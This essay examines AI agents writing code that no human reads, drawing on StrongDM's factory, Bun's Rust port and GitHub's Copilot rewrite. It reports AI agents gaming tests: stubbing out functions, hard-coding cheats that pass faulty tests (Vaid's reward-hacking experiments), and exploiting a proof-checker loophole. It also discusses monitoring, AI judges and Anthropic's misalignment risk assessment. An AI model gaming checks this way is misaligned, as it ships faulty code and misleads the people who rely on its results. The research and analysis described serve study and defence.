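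Another small factory has published more data. *What validation looks like in a two-person software factory* (Cate, 2026) reports how many changes two people and their agents accepted each month and how many hotfixes, or urgent changes to the live product, they made. Accepted changes rose from 31 in April 2026 to 931 in November.

| Month in 2026 | Hotfixes | Of which repaired defects |
|---|---|---|
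| August | 8 | 7 |
| October | 4 | 2 |
| November | 4 | 1 |

There was only one hotfix, or urgent repair, in July and one in September. The November figures work out to one for every 931 accepted changes, which is impressive. But hotfix counts leave out faults that nobody had noticed yet or that could wait for an ordinary change. The factory's owners collected the figures, and one product is weak evidence about others. Still, a team of two published figures that StrongDM's team did not.

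Checks on this scale are expensive. Cate's automated testing consistently costs more than the AI itself. McCarthy recommends spending at least $1,000 per engineer per day on AI models, which Willison estimates at $20,000 a month. Willison finds the method much less interesting at that price, especially if competitors can use agents to copy a new feature within hours. He manages with a $200 monthly subscription, but he doesn't run many simulated testers around the clock.

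### What happened to the factory

Delinea, a larger security company, completed its purchase of StrongDM on 5 March 2026, within a month of McCarthy's essay. In its announcement, Delinea (2026) praises StrongDM's way of controlling access but doesn't mention the factory, so the sale isn't evidence about the quality of the factory's code.

Two weeks later, Yubico (2026), which makes physical security keys, announced a joint product with Delinea, StrongDM's new owner, for companies that run AI software factories. Before an agent can take a step with serious consequences, such as releasing a program, a person has to approve it with one of these keys. The product can prove that a particular person approved a release, but not that the person had good reason to. Delinea was now selling a way to require human approval, soon after buying a company known for banning human review, though the announcement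 doesn't say that StrongDM's own team used the product.

McCarthy has continued with the idea. Heavybit (2026) advertised a talk by him in May about the copied services, and still described him as StrongDM's co-founder. By October, IT Revolution's *Enterprise AI Summit* listed him as the founder and chief executive of Diffusion AI. According to his biography there, he now works on software factories for "high-consequence settings". Results from those settings would be much more informative than demonstrations, but only if he publishes the failures as well as the successes.

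### Robert Martin stops reading code

In July 2026 the argument spread well beyond software factories. Robert C. Martin is the author of *Clean Code*, a famous guide to writing readable code. On 23 July he wrote that he no longer read any of the code his agents produced, because he couldn't otherwise take advantage of their speed (quoted in Seemann, 2026, *Releasing AI-generated software*). Instead, he surrounded the agents with what he called "extreme constraints", including several kinds of test, measures of code quality and mutation testing.

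Mutation testing checks the tests. A tool makes a small error in the code on purpose and reruns the tests. If they still pass, they are too weak. In the payment program, the tool might replace *a* ≤ *b* with *a* < *b*, so that customers can no longer spend their whole balance. Tests that try £80 and £120 on an account with £100 would still pass, because both versions approve the first payment and refuse the second. The programmer then knows to add a test for exactly £100.

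But this technique shows only how well the tests detect changes to the code, not whether the code is right. Suppose an agent writes "return true" and a single test in which the program should approve £80. The tool changes "true" to "false", the test fails, and the tests get a perfect mark, even though the program approves every amount. The tool can't find the −£50 mistake either, because the program has no line that checks for negative amounts for the tool to alter.

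Noqta's *Uncle Bob's AI Workflow* (2026) quotes Martin's main defence, that he doesn't read what a compiler produces either. Chlipala made a similar comparison, but he wanted a complete formal specification first. A compiler starts from a language with exact rules, and widely used compilers have been tested on millions of programs. Martin's agents start from instructions in ordinary language and may write different code each time. Martin does say that he trusts a properly constrained AI only "within limits".

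Programmers soon divided into two camps. *No-Look Coding and the Five Stages of Grief* (Kindel, 2026) describes one that insisted on reading every line and another that called reading code a bad habit. Kindel, who started programming in 1981 and led teams that built parts of Windows Media Center, agreed with Martin.

*Uncle Bob Stopped Reading the Code* (Goldsmith, 2026) quotes a post of 19 August in which Martin wrote that controlling the agents took all his engineering skill, although he barely looked at the code. He ran the program and had one agent diagnose its problems, another fix them and another audit the fixes. An agent then repaired whatever the audit found.

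By September, Martin had changed his approach to the constraints but not to reading code. The software engineer Martin Fowler listed Martin's harness as "obviated", meaning no longer needed, in *Fragments* (2026). In October, Seemann also wrote that Martin had walked back his use of the harness, but doesn't suggest that he had gone back to reading code. This makes his example harder for either side to use. In July, he trusted unread code because of the constraints, so if he has dropped them, he needs a different reason to trust it now.

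### What justifies belief in unread code

Seemann first reacted to Martin's post by asking how anyone could know that unread code was correct. He then realised that reading code had never guaranteed that it was correct. Programmers regularly misread code, including their own, and miss a loop that runs once too often or a value that changes unexpectedly. He accepts that review is one of the more effective ways to find faults, but he doesn't think it finds all of them.

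Seemann thinks software engineering depends on making falsifiable predictions about a program and testing them quickly. For example, an engineer might predict that a payment program will never let two simultaneous payments overdraw an account, then send it thousands of pairs of payments. If the prediction holds up in a test that could easily have proved it false, the engineer has a reason to believe it, whether or not anyone has read the code. By this standard, a test that only ever expects a yes provides very weak evidence, because "return true" would pass it.

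Seemann used to doubt that agents could check other agents, because the checkers would need checking too, and so on without end. He now thinks that human methods have the same problem. A programmer who writes tests first can still forget one, and may never find out. He compares AI programmers to self-driving cars, which need to be safer than human drivers but not perfect. He sees no fundamental barrier to AI programmers reaching that point, though he doesn't claim that they have.

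This seems right, but "better than people" is a claim about failure rates, and the StrongDM team hasn't published any. An average can also hide the failures that matter most. A process that halves the number of misplaced buttons but doubles the number of unauthorized people who can open the payroll would have fewer faults in total but be much worse. Seemann himself similarly distinguishes faults that people can fix afterwards from those that crash a spacecraft or give a patient a fatal dose of radiation.

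Willison finds the ban on review fascinating but hard to accept. He asks how it could be sensible when language models make mistakes that no human would, and he is surprised that a team is building security software this way. Still, he sees the factory as a glimpse of one possible future and thinks even teams with small budgets could learn from it. He is most interested in how agents can prove that their code works without a person reviewing every line.

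Fowler quotes him in September 2026 as increasingly convinced that coding agents make software engineering harder, because getting the most from them takes "extraordinary discipline and knowledge". Martin gave a similar account in August. He and Martin are both experts with decades of experience, so any success they have with code they haven't read may not carry over to programmers who couldn't have written the program themselves.

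### How strong a check reading was

Reading code has always been a weaker check than its strictest defenders assume. Reviewers missed Heartbleed, and the formal inspections that Capers Jones studied missed more than a third of hidden defects. Cate (2026) writes in *Attempting to reverse engineer code review* that reviewers present subjective opinions as objective. As a manager, Cate watched code reviews closely because team conflict was most likely to appear there.

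A simple calculation shows how much human review can add to automatic checks. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 changes contain a serious fault, that reviewers catch 60% of these and automatic checks catch 90%, and that neither ever rejects a sound change.

| Checks used | Changes accepted | Faulty changes among them | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 880 | 80 | 9.1% |
| Automatic checks only | 820 | 20 | 2.4% |
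| Both, with unrelated misses | 808 | 8 | 1.0% |
| Both, if readers miss everything the automatic checks miss | 820 | 20 | 2.4% |

These rates are invented, and nobody outside StrongDM knows what its scenarios catch. But if automatic checks were this good, a team could release fewer faults by using them instead of reading the code. Doing both would be better still, as long as readers notice some of the faults the checks miss, so the value of reading depends more on which faults readers find than on how many.

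Some faults are much easier to find by reading the code. Any programmer would immediately notice "return true", or a line that always approves one secret card number, which an attacker might have persuaded an agent to add. A scenario would reveal the secret number only if a simulated customer happened to use it. But a reader can easily miss two payments that interfere with each other, while thousands of simulated customers paying at the same time might reveal the problem within minutes.

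The faults that human readers are good at finding in code are some of the most dangerous for StrongDM. Its scenarios can give strong evidence that the right people get access, but weaker evidence that nobody else does. That is a reason to have a person read the code that grants permissions, even if the interface code goes unread.

The amount of code makes this harder but not impossible. At 200 to 400 lines an hour, one person would need 80 to 160 hours to read all of cxdb. A company could do that once for an important program, and could read only the critical parts of a larger one. It could not practically reread everything each time agents rewrote it. Two people certainly couldn't read 931 changes a month with much care.

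Many engineers are already giving up on complete human review. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude now writes about 90% of the code for Anthropic's coding agent. One change went through more than fifty rounds of review in a night, and nobody on the team has a complete picture of the program. In *The end of manual code review?* (2026), Chris Stokel-Walker reports that the chief executive of JetBrains, which makes programming tools, expects manual review to disappear within two years. Osmani no longer advises people to read every line either, although in *The Code Nobody Reads* (2026) he still wants a person to be responsible for each decision to release.

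It is reasonable, then, not to require a person to read all the code, but it is harder to justify forbidding people to read any of it. The ban may have been useful as an experiment, since it forced the team to build better checks instead of repairing code by hand. In a finished product, it mainly removes a source of information. If a customer reports that a stranger opened the payroll, engineers who aren't allowed to look at the code have to rely on the agents to explain what happened. Horthy's team tried ignoring its code for four months and ended up debugging it by hand.

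StrongDM's rule bans only human reviewers, so AI can still review code. The model that searched Firefox read the source code and found faults that people and random testing had both missed. AI reviewers also seem to benefit from code that people would find easy to read. Fowler reports an experiment on 465 proposed changes in which agents spent up to 22 to 35% more on reviewing and fixing untidy code, depending on the model. If agents both write and review the code, it will still need to be clear, and the reviewers will need to notice the mistakes that the agents that wrote it tend to make.

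## An experiment on whether AI agents can check one another

When people stop reading code, AI agents have to find one another's mistakes, often while sharing files and results with the agents that wrote the code. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether agents that can see one another's work learn to cheat from one another. Vaid, a researcher at Harvard Business School, ran 17 experiments with six models and 20,111 agents. Vaid preregistered all 17, writing down the design, the main measure and the predictions before collecting any results.

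### A test that correct code fails

Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. For the payment program, an example would be a test that expects approval of a £120 payment from an account holding £100. The agents were told not to change the tests or write special code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

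An honest agent could therefore submit correct code that failed the faulty test, or report the test. A cheating agent might add a line that approves £120 whenever the balance is exactly £100.

Vaid used a program to flag submissions that probably involved cheating. AI models then reviewed all the flagged submissions and a tenth of the rest, with no information about which condition each came from. So the study itself relied on AI checkers, but they had an exact definition of cheating to apply, which reviewers of ordinary code rarely have.

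### How the cheating spread

Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16, which worked on each problem for three rounds. From the second round on, agents could open a record of the code their teammates had just submitted. An automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't.

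A third of the agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Among agents that later saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Differences between the problems may explain part of that gap. The cheats came from live teammates, so an agent was more likely to see one on a problem where cheating was easy. In later experiments Vaid planted the cheats instead, and the effect was still large, though it varied between models.

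| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in the record | With one | With three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it could see an accepted cheat.

Much of the first-round cheating came from one sentence, which told agents that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Agents who worked alone and read this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 trials, while agents who worked in teams with an empty record and did not read it cheated in 4 of 68, although both groups had the same rule against cheating. This matters for software factories because a factory has to tell its agents something about how it will judge their work.

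Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours without any labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. Where the honest agents said nothing, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. These figures are for one problem. On a second, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so cheating doesn't always spread when agents can see it.

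Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. An accepted cheat may act as permission, and some agents mentioned the acceptance in their written reasoning. It also shows agents a method, because every correct solution failed and the teammate's code was the only example that passed. Both probably contribute. When Vaid added a line saying an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying by Luna fell from 96% to 68%, which suggests that permission matters but isn't the whole cause.

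The experiments don't show how often this happens in real projects. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task contained a test that no honest agent could pass.

### What an AI reviewer could do

In one experiment, an agent running Luna reviewed each submission and decided whether to accept it. It accepted only 1 of 172 cheats. This is encouraging because a model that often cheated was still very good at recognising cheating by others.

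However, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated too, although the reviewer had nearly always rejected it. A reviewer that kept working this well would also reject most of the new cheats, so the main harm would be wasted work. The danger is greater when acceptance depends on an automatic test, since a cheat that passes the test reaches users as well as other agents. Vaid suggests studying whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop the copying.

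Warnings from honest agents helped if they came early. When the record contained an unlabelled cheat, 54 of 84 agents cheated. A message in the team chat naming the faulty test and the rule reduced this to 18. But once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated even after a warning. An honest agent's note in the record, next to its own code, made almost no difference.

The habit also carried over to new work. When both problems were in the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. An organisation can therefore remove much of the effect by starting a new session for each task.

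### The arithmetic of shared blind spots

Luna's reviewer could recognize cheating, but ordinary mistakes can be harder to catch because a reviewer may make the same wrong assumption as the author.

Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 changes are faulty and that a checker misses 10% of faults. If the checker's misses are unrelated to the author's mistakes, 10 faulty changes get through, or 1% of all changes. If instead half the faults are of a kind that both the author and the checker overlook, the checker misses all 50 of those and 10% of the other 50, so 55 faulty changes get through, or 5.5%.

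More generally, let *f* be the share of changes that are faulty, *s* the share of faults in the blind spot and *m* the share of other faults that each checker misses. With *k* checkers that share the blind spot but otherwise miss faults independently, the share of changes that ship with a fault is

*f* × (*s* + (1 − *s*)*m*ᵏ)

| Checkers | No shared blind spot | Half the faults in a shared blind spot |
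|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5.5% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 5.05% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 5.005% |

Each extra checker cuts the number of faults by nine-tenths if there is no blind spot, but if there is a blind spot, no number of similar checkers can bring the share below *f* × *s*, which is 5% here. Even if only one fault in twenty is in the blind spot, the minimum is 0.5%, five times what two independent checkers would let through.

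An organisation might not notice the problem if its engineers test the checker by planting faults that people typically make. They could find that it misses 10% of these and expect 1% of changes to ship with a fault, even though it would miss 55% of the faults its AI programmer makes. To measure the checker properly, they have to test it on the AI programmer's faults, including some that other methods found later.

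### Programs that failed together

Engineers faced this problem long before AI could write code. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write versions of a program from the same specification. All the versions run on the same input, and the system uses the majority answer. The method works best if the versions fail independently, which its supporters had usually assumed.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this with students at two American universities. Working separately, the students wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran a million more.

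The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the tests, and eight failed on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply only about 126 such tests.

About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. For example, the programs had to decide whether three points lay on a straight line, and more than one student checked whether the angle between them was 0 degrees but forgot that it could also be 180. Knight and Leveson blamed an incomplete understanding of geometry, not an ambiguous specification. Some faults appeared in programs from both universities, and the most experienced real-time programmer made several of the same mistakes as other students.

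Comparing two programs would still have revealed the great majority of failures. A program chosen at random failed on about 702 inputs in a million, while two chosen at random failed together on about 13. If the programs had failed independently, the second figure would have been below one, so comparing two programs would have missed over 30 times as many failures as the theory predicted.

Knight and Leveson warned that their result came from one small problem and might not apply to others, and they said it didn't make N-version programming useless. Some of the method's supporters attacked the experiment anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately.

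Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming that failures are independent when software on which lives depend must have an extremely low failure rate. Joint failures would then be so rare that engineers couldn't run enough tests to count them.

### Mistakes that AI models share

Models from different companies might seem more independent than students on similar courses. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Among the questions that both models in a pair got wrong, the researchers measured how often the two had picked the same wrong answer.

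On a set of questions answered by 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. On a larger set, with 349 models and usually more options per question, the models matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

More accurate models agreed more often in their mistakes, even if they came from different companies and had different designs. This counts against the hope that better models will also be more independent checkers. Some of the agreement could be due to errors in the answer key, since two good models would then give the same correct answer and both be marked wrong. The questions also tested facts and reasoning, not code, so we can't use the figures to estimate how often two AI programmers would make the same mistake.

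Kim and colleagues then used some models to judge others. A judge tended to overrate models weaker than itself, because it approved wrong answers that it would also have given. The effect was often larger for models from the judge's own company. StrongDM's AI judges could have the same weakness.

Adding judges doesn't solve this if they make similar mistakes. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites recent work on panels of AI judges with the title *Nine judges, two effective votes*. A standard statistical formula shows how that could happen. If the errors of each pair of judges have a correlation of ρ, then *n* judges are worth about

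*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ at 0.44, nine judges are worth two, and a hundred are worth about 2.2.

### What confidence in one company's models rested on

Besides making mistakes and taking shortcuts, agents may break rules deliberately. Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that agents that are safe individually often aren't safe in groups. An organisation that uses one company's models both to write and to check its code depends heavily on how well that company understands those models.

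In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from *misalignment* as low. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. The rating had been "very low" in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The report's first supporting claim is that the models are unlikely to be very capable of acting covertly. Other claims concern how the company trains, tests and monitors them.

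METR, a group that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and they put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

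Limited ability is a fragile basis for trusting AI to oversee AI, because it protects people less as models improve. It is also a strange basis for a software company, which wants its AI reviewers to be as capable as possible.

The review wasn't fully independent either. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. METR had much more access for a second review, which covered the risk from AI that automates AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. The risk report also includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. Claude may have noticed real weaknesses in the assessment,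 but it is the model least suited to finding problems with Claude that its developers have missed.

### Making the checks more independent

Supporters of indirect control can accept all this and still reply that checks don't have to be perfectly independent. Comparing two of Knight and Leveson's programs would have revealed, on average, about 98% of one program's failures. An organisation mainly needs to be able to combine checks that fail for different reasons, and AI has made that much cheaper. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that cost was a major obstacle to writing several versions of a program, and that people are experimenting with the idea again now that language models can write the versions.

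The easiest step is to use a different model as the checker. In Vaid's study, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test every time, while OpenAI's models often copied the cheat, so a team using both would have had a good chance of learning about the problem. But Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the better choice may depend on the task. Kim and colleagues found that two models from different companies agreed in their mistakes only about 2 to 7 percentage points less often than similar pairs from one company. The company is therefore a poor guide, and it would be better to choose a checker that has caught the particular mistakes the AI programmer tends to make.

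Proof checkers are independent in a stronger sense, because they weren't trained on the same code as the AI programmer and don't share its habits. But they have to be sound. In September 2026, Google DeepMind researchers described an experiment in which 100 agents worked on 71 mathematical conjectures in Lean. According to tbreak, one agent found a loophole in a lightweight proof checker, and fake solutions to all the remaining problems spread through a shared library within 27 minutes. Other agents audited the fakes, warned their peers and filed complaints without human prompting. Some agents can evidently act as honest checkers even when others cheat, but somebody has to give them the power to stop fake solutions from spreading.

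Vaid recommends that the system label code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, which the agents can't see. This would remove much of the temptation to cheat, provided the hidden tests were right and could overrule a faulty visible one, because honest code would then pass. But like StrongDM's scenarios, hidden tests could miss a cheat already in the code, such as the line that approves £120 only when the balance is exactly £100. A person reading the code would notice that line, and it would make any attempt to prove that the program never approves more than the balance fail.

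## The rewrite of Bun and what its maintainers can still understand

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version himself over a year, in the programming language Zig. In May 2026, his AI agents replaced all of the Zig code with Rust. They produced up to 1,300 lines a minute, about 200 times as fast as a careful reviewer reads, and people can only notice a bad line of code if they have time to read it.

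Programmers used to avoid rewrites on this scale. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) quotes Joel Spolsky's warning from 2000 that starting again is "the single worst strategic mistake" a software company can make. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* explains that a nine-month estimate can grow to more than two years because engineers keep adding features to the old version, which the new one then needs too. Sumner thinks that without AI, three engineers who knew Bun well would have needed about a year for the rewrite, and says the team would never have done it.

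### How 64 agents ported the code

Sumner wanted a mechanical translation that kept Bun's structure and behaviour and changed only the language. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express common Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote up the results as a guide. Other agents then worked out how long the program needed each piece of memory and recorded it in a second document, because Rust's compiler requires this information, while Zig leaves it to the programmer to keep track. Sumner read both documents and tried them on three files before starting on all 1,448.

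At the peak, 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each task, one agent wrote the code, two reviewed it and another applied their corrections. The reviewers saw the change but not the writer's reasoning, and their instructions were to assume that the code was wrong. One reviewer caught code that compiled without errors but released a block of memory while a library was still using it. The library would then have released the same memory again.

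The first complete draft didn't run. The agents worked through about 16,000 compiler errors and then the failing tests, while Sumner watched for problems and changed their instructions. When he asked them to make the code compile, some replaced the troublesome functions with empty stand-ins, much as StrongDM's agents had written "return true". Others wrote long comments defending their workarounds, so he told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification. He preferred to correct the process and let the agents redo the work rather than repair the code by hand.

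Bun's tests were in TypeScript, so the same tests could check both the old and new versions. On Linux, 60,624 tests made almost 1.4 million checks. The agents didn't skip or delete any tests, and Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running. On 14 May, 11 days after the work began, the new version passed the tests on all six combinations of operating system and processor, and he merged it into the main codebase. The AI work up to then would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

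### The faults found afterwards

By July, the team had found and fixed 19 regressions, things that had worked before the rewrite and then broke. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, one line of Zig added a file to a list and checked the result in a single step. The Rust version ran only in debug builds, so in released builds the file was never added to the list, and some web pages stopped updating when a programmer changed them.

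In another case, an agent had put in a value of 64, marked as temporary in a comment beside it, where the Zig program used a much larger number. This cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects reached the limit. A person who knew both languages might have spotted either fault by reading the code, but the tests and the AI reviewers missed both.

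The team also counted 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the new version fixed. In one test, building a small project 2,000 times in a single session used 6.7 gigabytes of memory in the old version and 0.6 in the new one. The rewrite and the work that followed it therefore removed many more known bugs than they added, although there may be more regressions than the 19 known ones.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, began running on the Rust version on 17 June. Willison (2026), in *Claude Code uses Bun written in Rust now*, found the names of 563 Rust source files in his own copy. The first stable release for everyone else came on 20 August, according to *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026). The port took 11 days, but the team took another 14 weeks to release it, probably in part because the release included many new features. *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, a critical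 post by Piirainen, a longtime user, lists a series of missed release dates beginning with 7 July.

Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025. Sumner works there and used an unreleased version of its model Claude Fable 5 for much of the port, so his account also advertises his employer's product. But Bun's code is public, and Anthropic had a strong reason to want the port to work, because its own Claude Code is one of the main products that depend on Bun. Anthropic now both owns Bun and supplies the AI that writes and reviews much of its code.

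### GitHub's gradual rewrite

GitHub took a slower route with the software that runs its Copilot agent, which manages the agent's sessions, tools and calls to AI models. Programs such as Visual Studio Code rely on this software. *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) reports that agents wrote most of the new version, more than 800,000 lines of Rust, in about 14.5 weeks for roughly $120,000. Stephen Toub led the work, while teammates reviewed it and built the connections to other programming languages. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Toub (2026) says that a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents.

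InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that GitHub divided the rewrite into 128 pull requests. It ran the old and new code side by side so it could keep releasing the product. Sumner had decided against a gradual port because it requires temporary code to connect the two versions. His port was merged into the main codebase as one change that added 1,009,272 lines.

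Small steps make it easier to find which change caused a problem, but these steps weren't very small. If the 800,000 lines were spread evenly, each pull request would contain 6,250 lines, which would take about 16 hours to read carefully. Jovanović notes that no human read all of the new code. GitHub advertised the project as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents", which Jovanović considers true only in a narrow sense.

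### The arithmetic of reading

The table shows how long one person would take to read each program once at 400 lines an hour, the fast end of the usual recommendation.

| Program | Lines | Hours | 40-hour weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bun's old Zig code | 535,496 | 1,340 | 33 |
| Bun's new Rust code | about 780,000 | 1,950 | 49 |
| Copilot's new Rust code | about 800,000 | 2,000 | 50 |

To check Bun's translation, a reviewer would have to read the Zig and the Rust together, which would take about 82 weeks at 40 hours a week. That estimate is optimistic, since hardly anyone can read code carefully for that many hours each week.

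At $100 an hour for an engineer's time, reading the Rust code once would cost $195,000, not much more than the AI work did. The delay is a bigger problem than the cost. Ten engineers would need about five weeks to read what the agents wrote in 11 days, and the program would keep changing in the meantime. Piirainen reports that in one month of summer 2026, Bun's main bot made about 15,800 commits (saved sets of changes), or more than 500 a day, while Sumner made 790 that month.

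People can still choose what to read. Rust requires programmers to mark as "unsafe" any code whose memory use the compiler can't fully check. In July, Bun had about 27,000 such lines, which one person could read in 68 hours. The reader would also need to look at some of the surrounding code, but the job is manageable and covers many of the places where a memory error could still occur. But it wouldn't have revealed why web pages had stopped updating, because that fault had nothing to do with memory.

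### A program as a theory

Even someone who has read every line of a program may not understand it well enough to change it. The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued in his 1985 essay *Programming as Theory Building* that the essential part of a program is its makers' theory of it, by which he meant their practical grasp of the program. A programmer who has this theory can explain how the program relates to the world it serves and why each part is the way it is, and can see how to fit in something new. Naur thought code and documents could never fully record this theory.

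His main example was a compiler that a second team took over to extend. The second team had the code, full documentation and advice from the original team. It still proposed patches that would have spoiled the compiler's simplicity, instead of using the ways of extending it that were already built into its structure. The original team saw the problems at once and proposed simpler solutions. Some years later, when the original team no longer had any influence, further additions had made the structure largely useless.

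Naur's argument helps explain why Sumner could supervise the port. He had years of experience with Bun, and the agents kept its structure, so his theory of the program still applied. He checked that the AI reviewers were catching differences between the two versions, and he read much of the Zig and Rust side by side. He says anyone who understands the Zig code will understand the Rust. This would not have been true if the agents had designed a new structure meant only for machines.

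That advantage may not last. Sumner plans to make the code less like Zig, and Piirainen quotes him as saying that most proposed changes to Bun now "come from Claude prompting Claude". Each time agents change the design without a maintainer thinking it through, the maintainers' theory becomes slightly more outdated. *Brownfield Agentic Engineering* (Osmani, 2026) mentions a view that code becomes like an inherited system as soon as an agent writes it without a person making each decision.

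Naur also thought that once everyone with the theory had gone, nobody could fully recover it from the code. He advised new teams to consider discarding the old program and solving the problem afresh. That was usually far too expensive, but AI makes it more practical. Chlipala's plan to regenerate code whenever the specification changes sounds similar, but Naur wanted people to do the work again so that they would build a new theory, and regenerating the code automatically gives them no chance to do that.

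Perhaps AI agents could have the theory instead. They can already explain how parts of a program work and suggest changes that fit its design, and they can read all of Bun far faster than a new employee. Bun also kept improving after the port. Version 1.4 passes 1,517 more tests than version 1.3 from the test suite of Node.js, an older program that does the same job, although some of that progress came before the port. But agents depend on written records between sessions, and Naur argued that some of the reasons behind a design never get written down. It will take years of changes to show whether agents can keep Bun's design coherent.

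### The skill of taking over

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem among industrial plant operators in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves the operator to watch the machine and step in when it fails. But operators learn to control a plant by controlling it, and they lose the skill when they stop. The failures that remain are often the most difficult, so the operator needs more skill but gets less practice. Bainbridge added that people are bad at watching for rare events and can't stay attentive for much more than half an hour when almost nothing happens.

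She also argued that when a company automates a decision because a computer makes it better or faster than a person, the person can't check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Sumner was in this position when 64 agents were writing code faster than he could read it. He could tell that something was wrong with the empty functions and long comments because he had spent years writing such code by hand.

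His successors may not have that experience. Someone who joins Bun's team now could spend years directing agents without ever having to track down a memory error alone. Some developers already release programs in languages they don't know. Danjou, for instance, moved a command-line tool from Python to Rust without being able to write Rust.

### What developers understand of code they delegated

A randomised experiment supports part of Bainbridge's argument. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), asked 52 mostly junior developers to complete two small tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. All then took a quiz without AI, and the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the skill they would need most if the AI made a mistake. The AI group finished the tasks about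 two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter. Those who left most of the coding or debugging to it averaged under 40%, while those who asked it for explanations or asked about general ideas averaged at least 65%. The groups were small, and because people chose their own approach, more curious developers may simply have asked more questions. The experiment also measured what people learned in about an hour, not what a maintainer knows about a program after five years.

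*Echoes of AI* (2025), an experiment led by Markus Borg, tested whether AI-assisted code is harder for the next person to work on. It had 151 participants, nearly all of them professional developers. Some added a feature to a web application, with or without AI. Others then extended the results without AI, and neither the time they took nor the quality of their code differed significantly between AI-assisted and unassisted code. So AI-assisted code need not be harder to understand. The main loss may be that the person who delegated the work didn't learn from doing it. However, the experiment used AI assistants that helped a person write code, which is very different from one person supervising 64 agents.

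*Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (Mali, Leinonen and Edwards, 2026) surveyed people about their work between June and September 2026 and analysed answers from 48 who program with AI, including 33 software engineers. Each person rated the same 26 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), once for programming with AI and once without it.

| Statement | Without AI | With AI |
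|---|---|---|
| I have control over the design and architecture | 4.54 | 3.38 |
| I lose track of what a piece of code is supposed to do | 2.85 | 3.73 |
| I use a debugger to step through code | 3.92 | 2.69 |
| I talk through technical problems with colleagues | 4.00 | 3.06 |
| I find and fix bugs | 4.15 | 4.04 |

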